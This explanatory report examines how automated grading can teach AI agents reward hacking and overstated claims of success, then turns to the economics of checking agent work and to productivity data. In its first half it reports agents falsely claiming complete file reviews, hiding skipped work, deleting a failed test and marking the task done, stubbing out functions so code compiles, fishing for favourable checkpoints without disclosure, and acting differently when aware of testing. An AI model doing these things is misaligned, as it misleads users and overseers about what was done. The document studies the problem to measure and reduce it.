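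## Automated grading and overstated reports of success

Valentine blamed training that rewards what people like, but by the time he wrote, developers had begun to replace human raters with programs for some tasks. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known one or run tests on code. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that developers train the leading coding agents on real software projects and reward them for solving a task when its tests pass.

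Training with automated grading should weaken a model's habit of sounding smart, because confident prose doesn't help code pass a test. But the training also reinforces whatever behavior passes the check, and a model can pass a check without finishing the task.

### How a check becomes a habit

To train the model, a developer collects tasks and writes a program to check attempts at each one. The model attempts every task several times, and the program gives an attempt 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails. The developer then adjusts the model to make the choices in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted model.

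A common version of this method weights each attempt by its score minus the average score for the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The score often covers the whole attempt, which may contain hundreds of steps. Training can therefore strengthen steps that nobody has examined, just because they occurred in an attempt that scored well, as Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). An agent that skips testing its work and happens to pass becomes slightly more likely to skip testing again.

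Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. Training on hard tasks encourages it. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the check in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts always pass. If the model otherwise solves the task half the time, only about 2% of its passing attempts exploit the flaw. If it otherwise solves the task once in 1,000 attempts, about 91% do, so training mainly teaches it to exploit the flaw.

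Gui looked for this behaviour in finished models by giving them unseen problems in an environment where they could not obtain the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The pattern on hard problems fits that explanation, but a human programmer would also look for an existing fix, so searching for an answer is not always a sign of bad training.

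### Exact and partial checks

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so nearly all of what a model gains from training against the checker is real ability. A known final answer is a slightly weaker check, because a model can reach it by faulty reasoning. A test suite covers only the behaviour that its writer thought of. A language model may grade a market report against a list of requirements, but the report can meet them all while its main conclusion is wrong.

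This order roughly matches the results. GPT-6 Astra is almost perfect on the hardest FrontierMath problems, is weaker at software engineering, and cannot produce research that Epoch AI would accept without changes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also separates narrow tasks with verifiable results from research in which success is often unclear for a long time.

Other differences between these tasks could produce the same order, since a mathematics problem also supplies all the necessary information. Office tasks offer a partial test of whether exact checks matter. If they do, models should improve quickly at office work that a program can check. AutomationBench consists of such tasks, and models' rapid gains on it in 2026 fit this prediction. This evidence is only suggestive because developers rarely publish what they train on, but it gives some reason to expect models to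 improve faster at routine work in databases than at work that needs a reader's judgement.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even an exact check can encourage models to guess if it gives no credit for admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that such false but plausible statements persist partly because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

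Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever it has a chance of success. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and ranks higher with a score of 70.

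Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model needs to be right more than three times out of four for guessing to pay. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

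| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. Newer tests of office work also give no credit for it. An agent that asked which Meridian deal the message referred to would fail Zapier's task, just like an agent that updated the wrong one, although most managers would much prefer the question.

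The argument proves that guessing maximises the score, but it doesn't establish that this is why a particular model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that rewards affect guessing. Models trained on questions with checkable answers were also rewarded for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Developers could therefore correct the incentive, at least for questions with short answers, but a model that abstains more will score lower on any leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

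If a grader cannot tell whether an agent finished a long task, and gives no credit for a report that the agent could not do the last part, claiming to have finished can only raise the score.

### The Remote Labor Index's automated judge

A grader can easily miss unfinished work, as the Center for AI Safety found when it tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI agent. The agent opened the model's work and a professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the model's. The Center adjusted one threshold until the agent's acceptance rate for four earlier models was close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then tested the agent on two models it had not used for this adjustment.

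| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge also overstated progress. GPT-5.5 did about twice as well as the earlier models by the human verdicts, but about six times as well by the judge's. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so its verdicts could help a developer choose between two models, but a client could not learn from them how much of the work was usable.

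One project shows what such a judge can miss. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures. An image generator can show a room that does not fit the measurements, and such a picture is of little use to a builder.

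A judge can catch the substitution only by opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry, but agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. The judge therefore had much the same weakness as the agent it was grading. A developer who used this judge to score training attempts would reward the fake picture.

The Center set the threshold using models whose work people almost always rejected, and it may not suit work that is closer to acceptable, so the overestimates do not prove that newer models have learned to fool graders. The problem is smaller for OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which compares mostly documents and spreadsheets and agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

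Automated graders do much better when all the evidence is in text they can read. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that AI checkers found in papers evaluating public policies. That share rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error each, and the researchers measured false alarms with an older model, so the result does not show whether the newest checker is as good at leaving sound papers alone. It does suggest that graders failed on freelance projects more because they had trouble inspecting the files than because they were generally unable to criticise work.

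### Claims of finished work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes the same problem from the user's side. He used agents, mostly Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for long, difficult projects. The agents often stopped early, reported that they had finished, and left out or played down the parts they had skipped.

In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. It did no testing and left out a feature he had asked for. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

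Greenblatt suspected that the main cause was how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He thought models were improving faster at making work look good than at making it good. His evidence was his own experience with unusually difficult tasks, and he expected fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

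Smyth and colleagues measured the problem more systematically. In OverclaimBench, an agent has to review a set of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and report what it covered. Each model can process the text of all the files at once. The researchers then check the record of the agent's actions and count a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

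Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. The table gives the results for four of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
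| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones. False claims of a complete review also hid missed defects. Agents that made these claims missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

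These rates are too high to apply to all work with agents. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and they chose large collections with evidence spread across several files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

Epoch AI found misleading reports in a harder task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. At comparable running times, the valid part of GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method achieved none.

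Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all in its own.

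GPT-6 Astra scored higher in a later run, but its training data probably included the paper. The model based its method on a partial copy of the published one and never mentioned the source. A reader who saw only these write-ups would have thought AI research was much closer to being automated than it was.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real sessions that the research organisation Transluce examined with an automated judge. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then marked the conversion as complete.

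"Severe" covers only flagrant or damaging cases, so the total number of misleading reports must be higher. The sessions also include many small requests that an agent can easily finish. For routine programming, a firm should expect a rate closer to 1.8% than to OverclaimBench's figures, but it should expect a higher rate on long reviews that nobody wants to repeat by hand.

Correcting a false report takes time even in a supervised session. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Dongmei Zhang (2026) examined cases from the same public collection in which an agent later admitted that its report was wrong. Overstated success was the most common kind. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes. These figures cover only the cases that came to light. In an unattended process, the next program would act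 on the false report.

### Intent or inability

A model that cannot check its work may overstate its success even if training hasn't taught it to do so. GPT-6 Astra may not have detected what had gone wrong when it reported its empty test runs as a finding for Epoch AI. Most of the failed attempts in Thinkingbox that Li and colleagues examined produced no error message at the last step, so an agent could easily have mistaken a failure for a success.

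This explanation is less plausible for OverclaimBench, because the agent's own records listed the files it had opened. An agent may still lose track during a long session or repeat a false claim from another agent that did part of the work. But Greenblatt found that when he asked models directly, they typically admitted at once that they had not finished, so they could work out that the job was incomplete even though they had not volunteered it.

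Records from Epoch's research test show that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye still leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A model can write down that a step is misleading and later write a summary without connecting the two.

OpenAI has provided the most direct evidence that training can cause false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for merely looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The rate might have been higher without the change, but honesty about impossible tasks evidently did not carry over to tedious ones.

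Smyth and colleagues also suggest how the habit could develop even if every grade is correct. If every training task is easy enough for the model to finish, the model always does the work and reports success. Training then never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when a customer sets a longer task. They did not test either explanation by retraining a model.

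The remedy depends on the cause. Better tools for inspecting files would help an agent that can't see its mistakes, and a second agent that criticises the work might also help. Neither would remove a learned tendency to leave bad news out of the summary. Both causes probably contribute, with the inability to see mistakes mattering more for 3D models and the learned tendency mattering more for unopened files.

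### What system cards report

Developers now track these behaviours in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and the company acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding sessions.

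Anthropic's system cards describe the overall trend in alignment less confidently than they did in the spring. The card for Mythos Preview called it the company's best-aligned model on nearly every measure. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Catastrophic harm is a much graver matter than an unfinished review, but both concern how far test results predict what a model will do.

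Outside tests of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, found less cheating but no clear improvement in honesty about its work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of the remaining cases, Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers its own code used, and its account was so plausible that peralice at first blamed the grader. After a few days of testing, peralice tentatively judged that Fable 5.2 lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

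In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a prohibited shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 was therefore able to avoid the shortcut more often than it did without the line.

Models' awareness of being tested makes falling rates of false reports in system cards harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that, according to the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much,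 so a low rate of false reports in its tests may not hold for a customer's work.

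## When the cost of errors and checking allows unattended work

If a firm can't rely on an agent's own report of success, it has to check the work or accept some errors. The better choice depends on what a correct result is worth, what an error costs and what a check costs. These amounts vary so much between tasks that an agent may be ready to work unattended on one and far from ready on another.

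### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct result is worth V to a firm, an error that nobody catches costs L, and an agent is right with probability p. If nobody checks the work, the average gain per task is

pV − (1 − p)L

Unattended work has a positive expected value only if p, the probability that the agent is right, is greater than L/(V + L), where V is the value of a correct result and L is the cost of an error. If an error costs as much as a correct result is worth, the agent has to be right more than half the time. If an error costs 20 times as much, the agent has to be right just over 95% of the time, and at 100 times as much, just over 99%.

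The rule has the same form as the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams. A benchmark that deducts no points for wrong answers corresponds to a job in which errors have no consequences, and few such jobs exist.

A firm can also break even without a better model by reducing the cost of errors. Suppose it holds every payment for a day so that staff can cancel mistakes, and this cuts the cost of an error from 20 times the value of the task to twice the value. The accuracy required to break even then falls from 95% to 67%.

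### What checking costs

Breaking even only means that using the agent is better than leaving the task undone. Usually an employee already does the task, and the firm could also have the employee check the agent's work.

In an invented example, entering an invoice correctly is worth $10 to a firm, and an uncaught mistake costs $200. An employee costs $6 per invoice and gets 99% right. An agent costs $0.50 per invoice. When a reviewer catches one of the agent's mistakes, the employee re-enters the invoice correctly for another $6.

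| Arrangement | Average gain per invoice |
|---|---|
| Employee alone | $1.90 |
| 90% accurate agent, no check | −$11.50 |
| 90% accurate agent, $2 check that catches 90% of errors | $4.86 |
| 90% accurate agent, $5 check that catches 90% of errors | $1.86 |
| 90% accurate agent, $2 check that catches 50% of errors | −$3.30 |
| 99% accurate agent, no check | $7.40 |

A 90% accurate agent therefore works well as an assistant but is unacceptable as a replacement for the employee. When a quick and careful reviewer checks the agent's work, the firm gains more than twice as much per invoice as it does from the employee alone. Without the reviewer, the firm would do better to leave the invoices unprocessed.

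The gain from automating a task disappears if checking the output takes almost as long as doing the task. Comparing an invoice with a database entry is quick, but the only safe way to check a piece of research may be to repeat the analysis. The gain also disappears if the reviewer misses too many errors. For example, a reviewer who believes an agent's false claim that it read every file has no reason to open the files it skipped.

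The firm should stop checking only when the average saving from a check falls below its price. In the example, each caught error saves $204, so a $2 check that catches 90% of errors is worth keeping until the agent is about 98.9% accurate. At 97% accuracy, an unattended agent would be profitable, and more so than the employee, but the firm would make still more by keeping the reviewer. This could explain why firms keep people involved well after an agent has passed the break-even point.

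### Two large programs and a chart

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Until this year most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026, Bun's creator used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the cost of the model at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

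Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then had as many as 64 copies of Claude work on all 1,448. One agent wrote each change, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another made the corrections. Sumner did not read every line, but when he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions for all the agents instead of fixing the code by hand.

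Sumner could work this way because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and neither version of the program is, so the same tests ran unchanged on both. They make more than a million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner accepted the new version into the main project once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the agents had not skipped any.

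Some agents took the kind of shortcut that automated grading encourages. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they put empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors. Others added long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

Even so, the new version had 19 known faults that the old one did not. In one case, an agent had left a temporary number where a calculated limit belonged. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more. Neither the compiler nor a million checks had caught it. But the developers fixed all 19, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

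These mistakes were tolerable because users could return to the old version, which remained the official release while volunteers tried the new one. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so an outside check is useful. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released.

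GitHub did something similar when it moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. Agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in model costs. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub led the work but teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect it to other software. No one read all the new code. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the team made the change in stages, through 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review), and kept releasing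 the product throughout. If those pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many for anyone to check closely.

The chart task at Epoch AI is much smaller. Hong and colleagues write that Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try "most of the time", and that Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. That success rate would be poor for payroll, but it is good enough for a chart because someone who knows the data can see within seconds whether the chart is usable, and asking for another takes almost no effort.

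### What the successes have in common

In all three cases, checking was easy, errors were reversible, and an expert was in charge. Easy checks can make up for a lot of unreliability. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its changes right, and automatic tests catch 95% of the wrong ones but never reject a right one. Of 1,000 changes, the tests accept all 900 right ones and only five wrong ones, so more than 99% of the accepted changes are right. The agent only has to retry the 95 rejected changes.

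In both rewrites, the old program also specified what the new one should do in almost every situation, so the agents did not have to find out what people wanted. Most office work lacks this advantage. In SWE-CoWork, where agents had to get many of the requirements from colleagues, even the best agents completed few assignments.

None of the three is strictly production automation. The rewrites were single projects, and Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Within his project, though, the work resembled production automation because agents repeated small jobs thousands of times, such as fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, without a person checking each result. Sumner supervised the process and read a sample of the output.

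The rewrites did not necessarily replace anyone either. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the job, because it could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. The realistic alternative was to keep the old version and fix its bugs one at a time.

Both companies sell coding agents, and firms rarely publish accounts of rewrites they abandoned. The two cases show that such projects are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often similar attempts fail.

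### When the customer finds the error

Customer service is harder to automate because the customer often acts on an answer before anyone at the firm has seen it. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

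That chatbot predates today's agents, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose a correct answer saves an airline C$5 of staff time. If every wrong answer cost C$650, the chatbot would have to be right more than 99.2% of the time to save money. Most wrong answers don't lead to a claim, so the real threshold is lower, but the airline can't know how much lower until customers complain.

The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The models it used during this period were much weaker than those available now.

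Newer agents still make errors that a manager would not notice, such as the silent changes to company records in Li and colleagues' tests. A firm using an agent has no correct result to compare the records with, because it would not need the agent if it had one.

Work inside a firm can also be unsuitable for unattended automation when it takes a lot of effort to check. Rerunning the code from GPT-6 Astra's flawed pilot experiment would have produced the same false conclusion, so catching the error required someone who understood the experiment well enough to doubt it.

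### Engineering remedies and their measured effects

Sumner's main remedy was to have a second agent review the work. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they noticed that new code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible would release a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and that the same block would then be released twice.

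Sumner does not report how many errors the reviewers caught in total, and he did not try the project without them. His account shows that critics find real bugs, but not how many more faults Bun would have had otherwise. The Center for AI Safety's results with a critic on freelance projects have the same limitation.

Adding critics helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its results and a critic catches 70% of them, leaving errors in 3%. A second critic that caught 70% of the remaining errors would reduce that to 0.9%, but a copy of the first that overlooks the same things would leave it close to 3%. A critic also has to be able to force a real correction. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received sound criticism of their research papers and mostly responded by adding caveats.

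Requiring executable proof avoids relying on a critic's opinion, but it works only for claims that a computer can test. Bun's developers now run a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs, on every part of Bun that interprets code or data files. When an input exposes a bug, Claude has to reproduce the failure and propose a fix, which a person then reviews. By July, the fuzzer had run this code 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed changes. Valentine's scanner overwhelmed engineers with "potential" problems, but each of these reports includes a failure that anyone can repeat.

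Narrowing the task has the clearest measured effect. On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 50% more tasks when it had only the tools it needed, and even a small model completed nearly all the tasks with simple, explicit instructions. A firm can therefore gain a great deal by giving an agent a well-defined job, but someone has to sort the work first, and that sorting may have been the difficult part of the work.

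Limits on what an agent can do also help, especially if they don't depend on the agent following instructions. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, agents began overwriting one another's work, and Sumner solved this by forbidding the commands responsible. Some tests could exhaust the computer's memory, so he had the operating system limit the resources each process could use, though the machine still crashed several times.

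The last remedy is to have the agent pass uncertain cases to a person. Its value depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the 90% accurate agent from the invoice example enters 800 of 1,000 invoices and hands the other 200 to the employee. If those 200 include 80 of its 100 expected mistakes, the firm gains an average of $3.68 per invoice without checking any of the agent's entries. If the agent chooses the 200 at random, it leaves 80 mistakes in its entries, and the firm loses an average of $8.92 per invoice.

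Agents' confidence had not become a better guide on the open-ended tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, so it may be safer for a firm to decide for itself which requests go to a person, for example every refund above $500. It can also send people whole categories of request that the agent has handled inconsistently in repeated trials.

### Are organisations the bottleneck?

Many economists and business leaders think models could already do far more work if firms reorganised themselves. Rinehart (2026) compared this to electrification in written testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. Before electrification, factory owners arranged their machines around a large central engine and the belts it drove. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign theirs. By analogy, a firm that adds an agent to a process designed for people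 may see little benefit until it changes the process.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a version of this argument to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, in July 2026. He divided firms into three groups. Most have not really adopted AI. Some have become less productive for now, because they employ people to explore the technology but have not yet learned to use it. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and have clearly benefited. He thought firms were using only a small part of what existing models could do, so productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

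Adoption data are consistent with the first part of this picture. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, concludes that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Some firms have not tried AI, and others may have tried it and found that errors and checking cost too much. Both look the same in a survey of AI use, so we can't infer from low adoption why firms hold back. Similarly, the roughly 10% of firms that Furman estimates have succeeded may be better organised than their competitors, or they may happen to do more work that a computer can check.

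Epoch AI is a useful test because it has few of the usual obstacles to adopting language models. Its staff know the models well, were willing to automate their own jobs and wrote down what each task required. They handed over part of the chart work when a model became good enough, but in November Hong still found that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on its other tasks. Slow adoption can't explain that result. Hong and colleagues think the models' shortcomings may explain part of their small economic effect. Evidence from one research institute can't settle the question for the whole economy, where many tasks are more routine than Epoch's.

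### METR's studies of developers

Experiments on individual workers avoid some of the difficulties with organisations, since a programmer can start using AI without redesigning a company. METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. According to Willison, it recruited 16 experienced developers, took tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

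The error in the developers' own estimates may be the more lasting result, because firms often judge AI tools by asking employees how much time they save. The slowdown had a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, and applied to experts working on code they already knew. Willison attributed it to the amount of practice people need before these tools help them much, which would support the argument from slow adoption.

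METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the original study. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones that benefit most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured. The 2025 slowdown should not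 be quoted as a description of current tools, but the later study does not provide a reliable figure to replace it.

A newer design compares two AI models, so no one has to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training models, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

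This is good evidence that a better model can help people straight away, without organisational change. It does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it comes from a pilot on one task whose result a computer can time. Valentine saw little benefit from new models in 2025, but a few months of progress in 2026 made a large difference, at least on this task.

METR also studied Anthropic, which has adopted AI as fully as any company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, after an 11-week examination, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

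The acceleration applies to well-defined tasks with clear answers, where exam scores have also risen fastest, so it may be weak evidence about messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Furman's belief that committed firms can gain a lot. But Anthropic's researchers have unusually strong models and results they can measure automatically, so other firms could adopt AI just as enthusiastically and gain less.

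### What national productivity figures can detect

National statistics show little effect from AI so far. Carollo and colleagues judge that its effect on productivity is small, and think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a stricter measure, total factor productivity, which counts only the growth in output that additional labour and equipment can't explain. Adjusted for how hard firms were working their existing staff and machines, total factor productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

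Economists disagree about how to read such figures. Furman told Yicai that AI may have added a total of half a percentage point to productivity growth since 2019. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same outlet that he found no "AI miracle" in the data for 2024 and 2025, and that 2026 looked worse.

A real effect could be too small to detect. If firms that produce a tenth of national output became 10% more productive over two years, they would add only about half a percentage point a year to national productivity growth, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. The CSIS figures also end before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They are good evidence against a large productivity boom by early 2026, but they can't show whether agents work well in the firms that use them.

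In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the rise in share prices that came with it. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. The effect was small mainly because the US imports most of the equipment.

The calculation covers spending on AI and leaves out any benefit from using it. It would give the same 0.3% if every agent were perfect or if none of them worked, so people who cite the figure as proof that AI doesn't improve productivity are misreading it. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

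The argument from slow adoption is strongest where firms could make checking cheaper but have not done so. Bun had its million checks before any agent could use them. A company without good tests, clear rules or a way to undo changes would have to build them first. Until it does, it may still have to pay someone to inspect every result, even with a better model.
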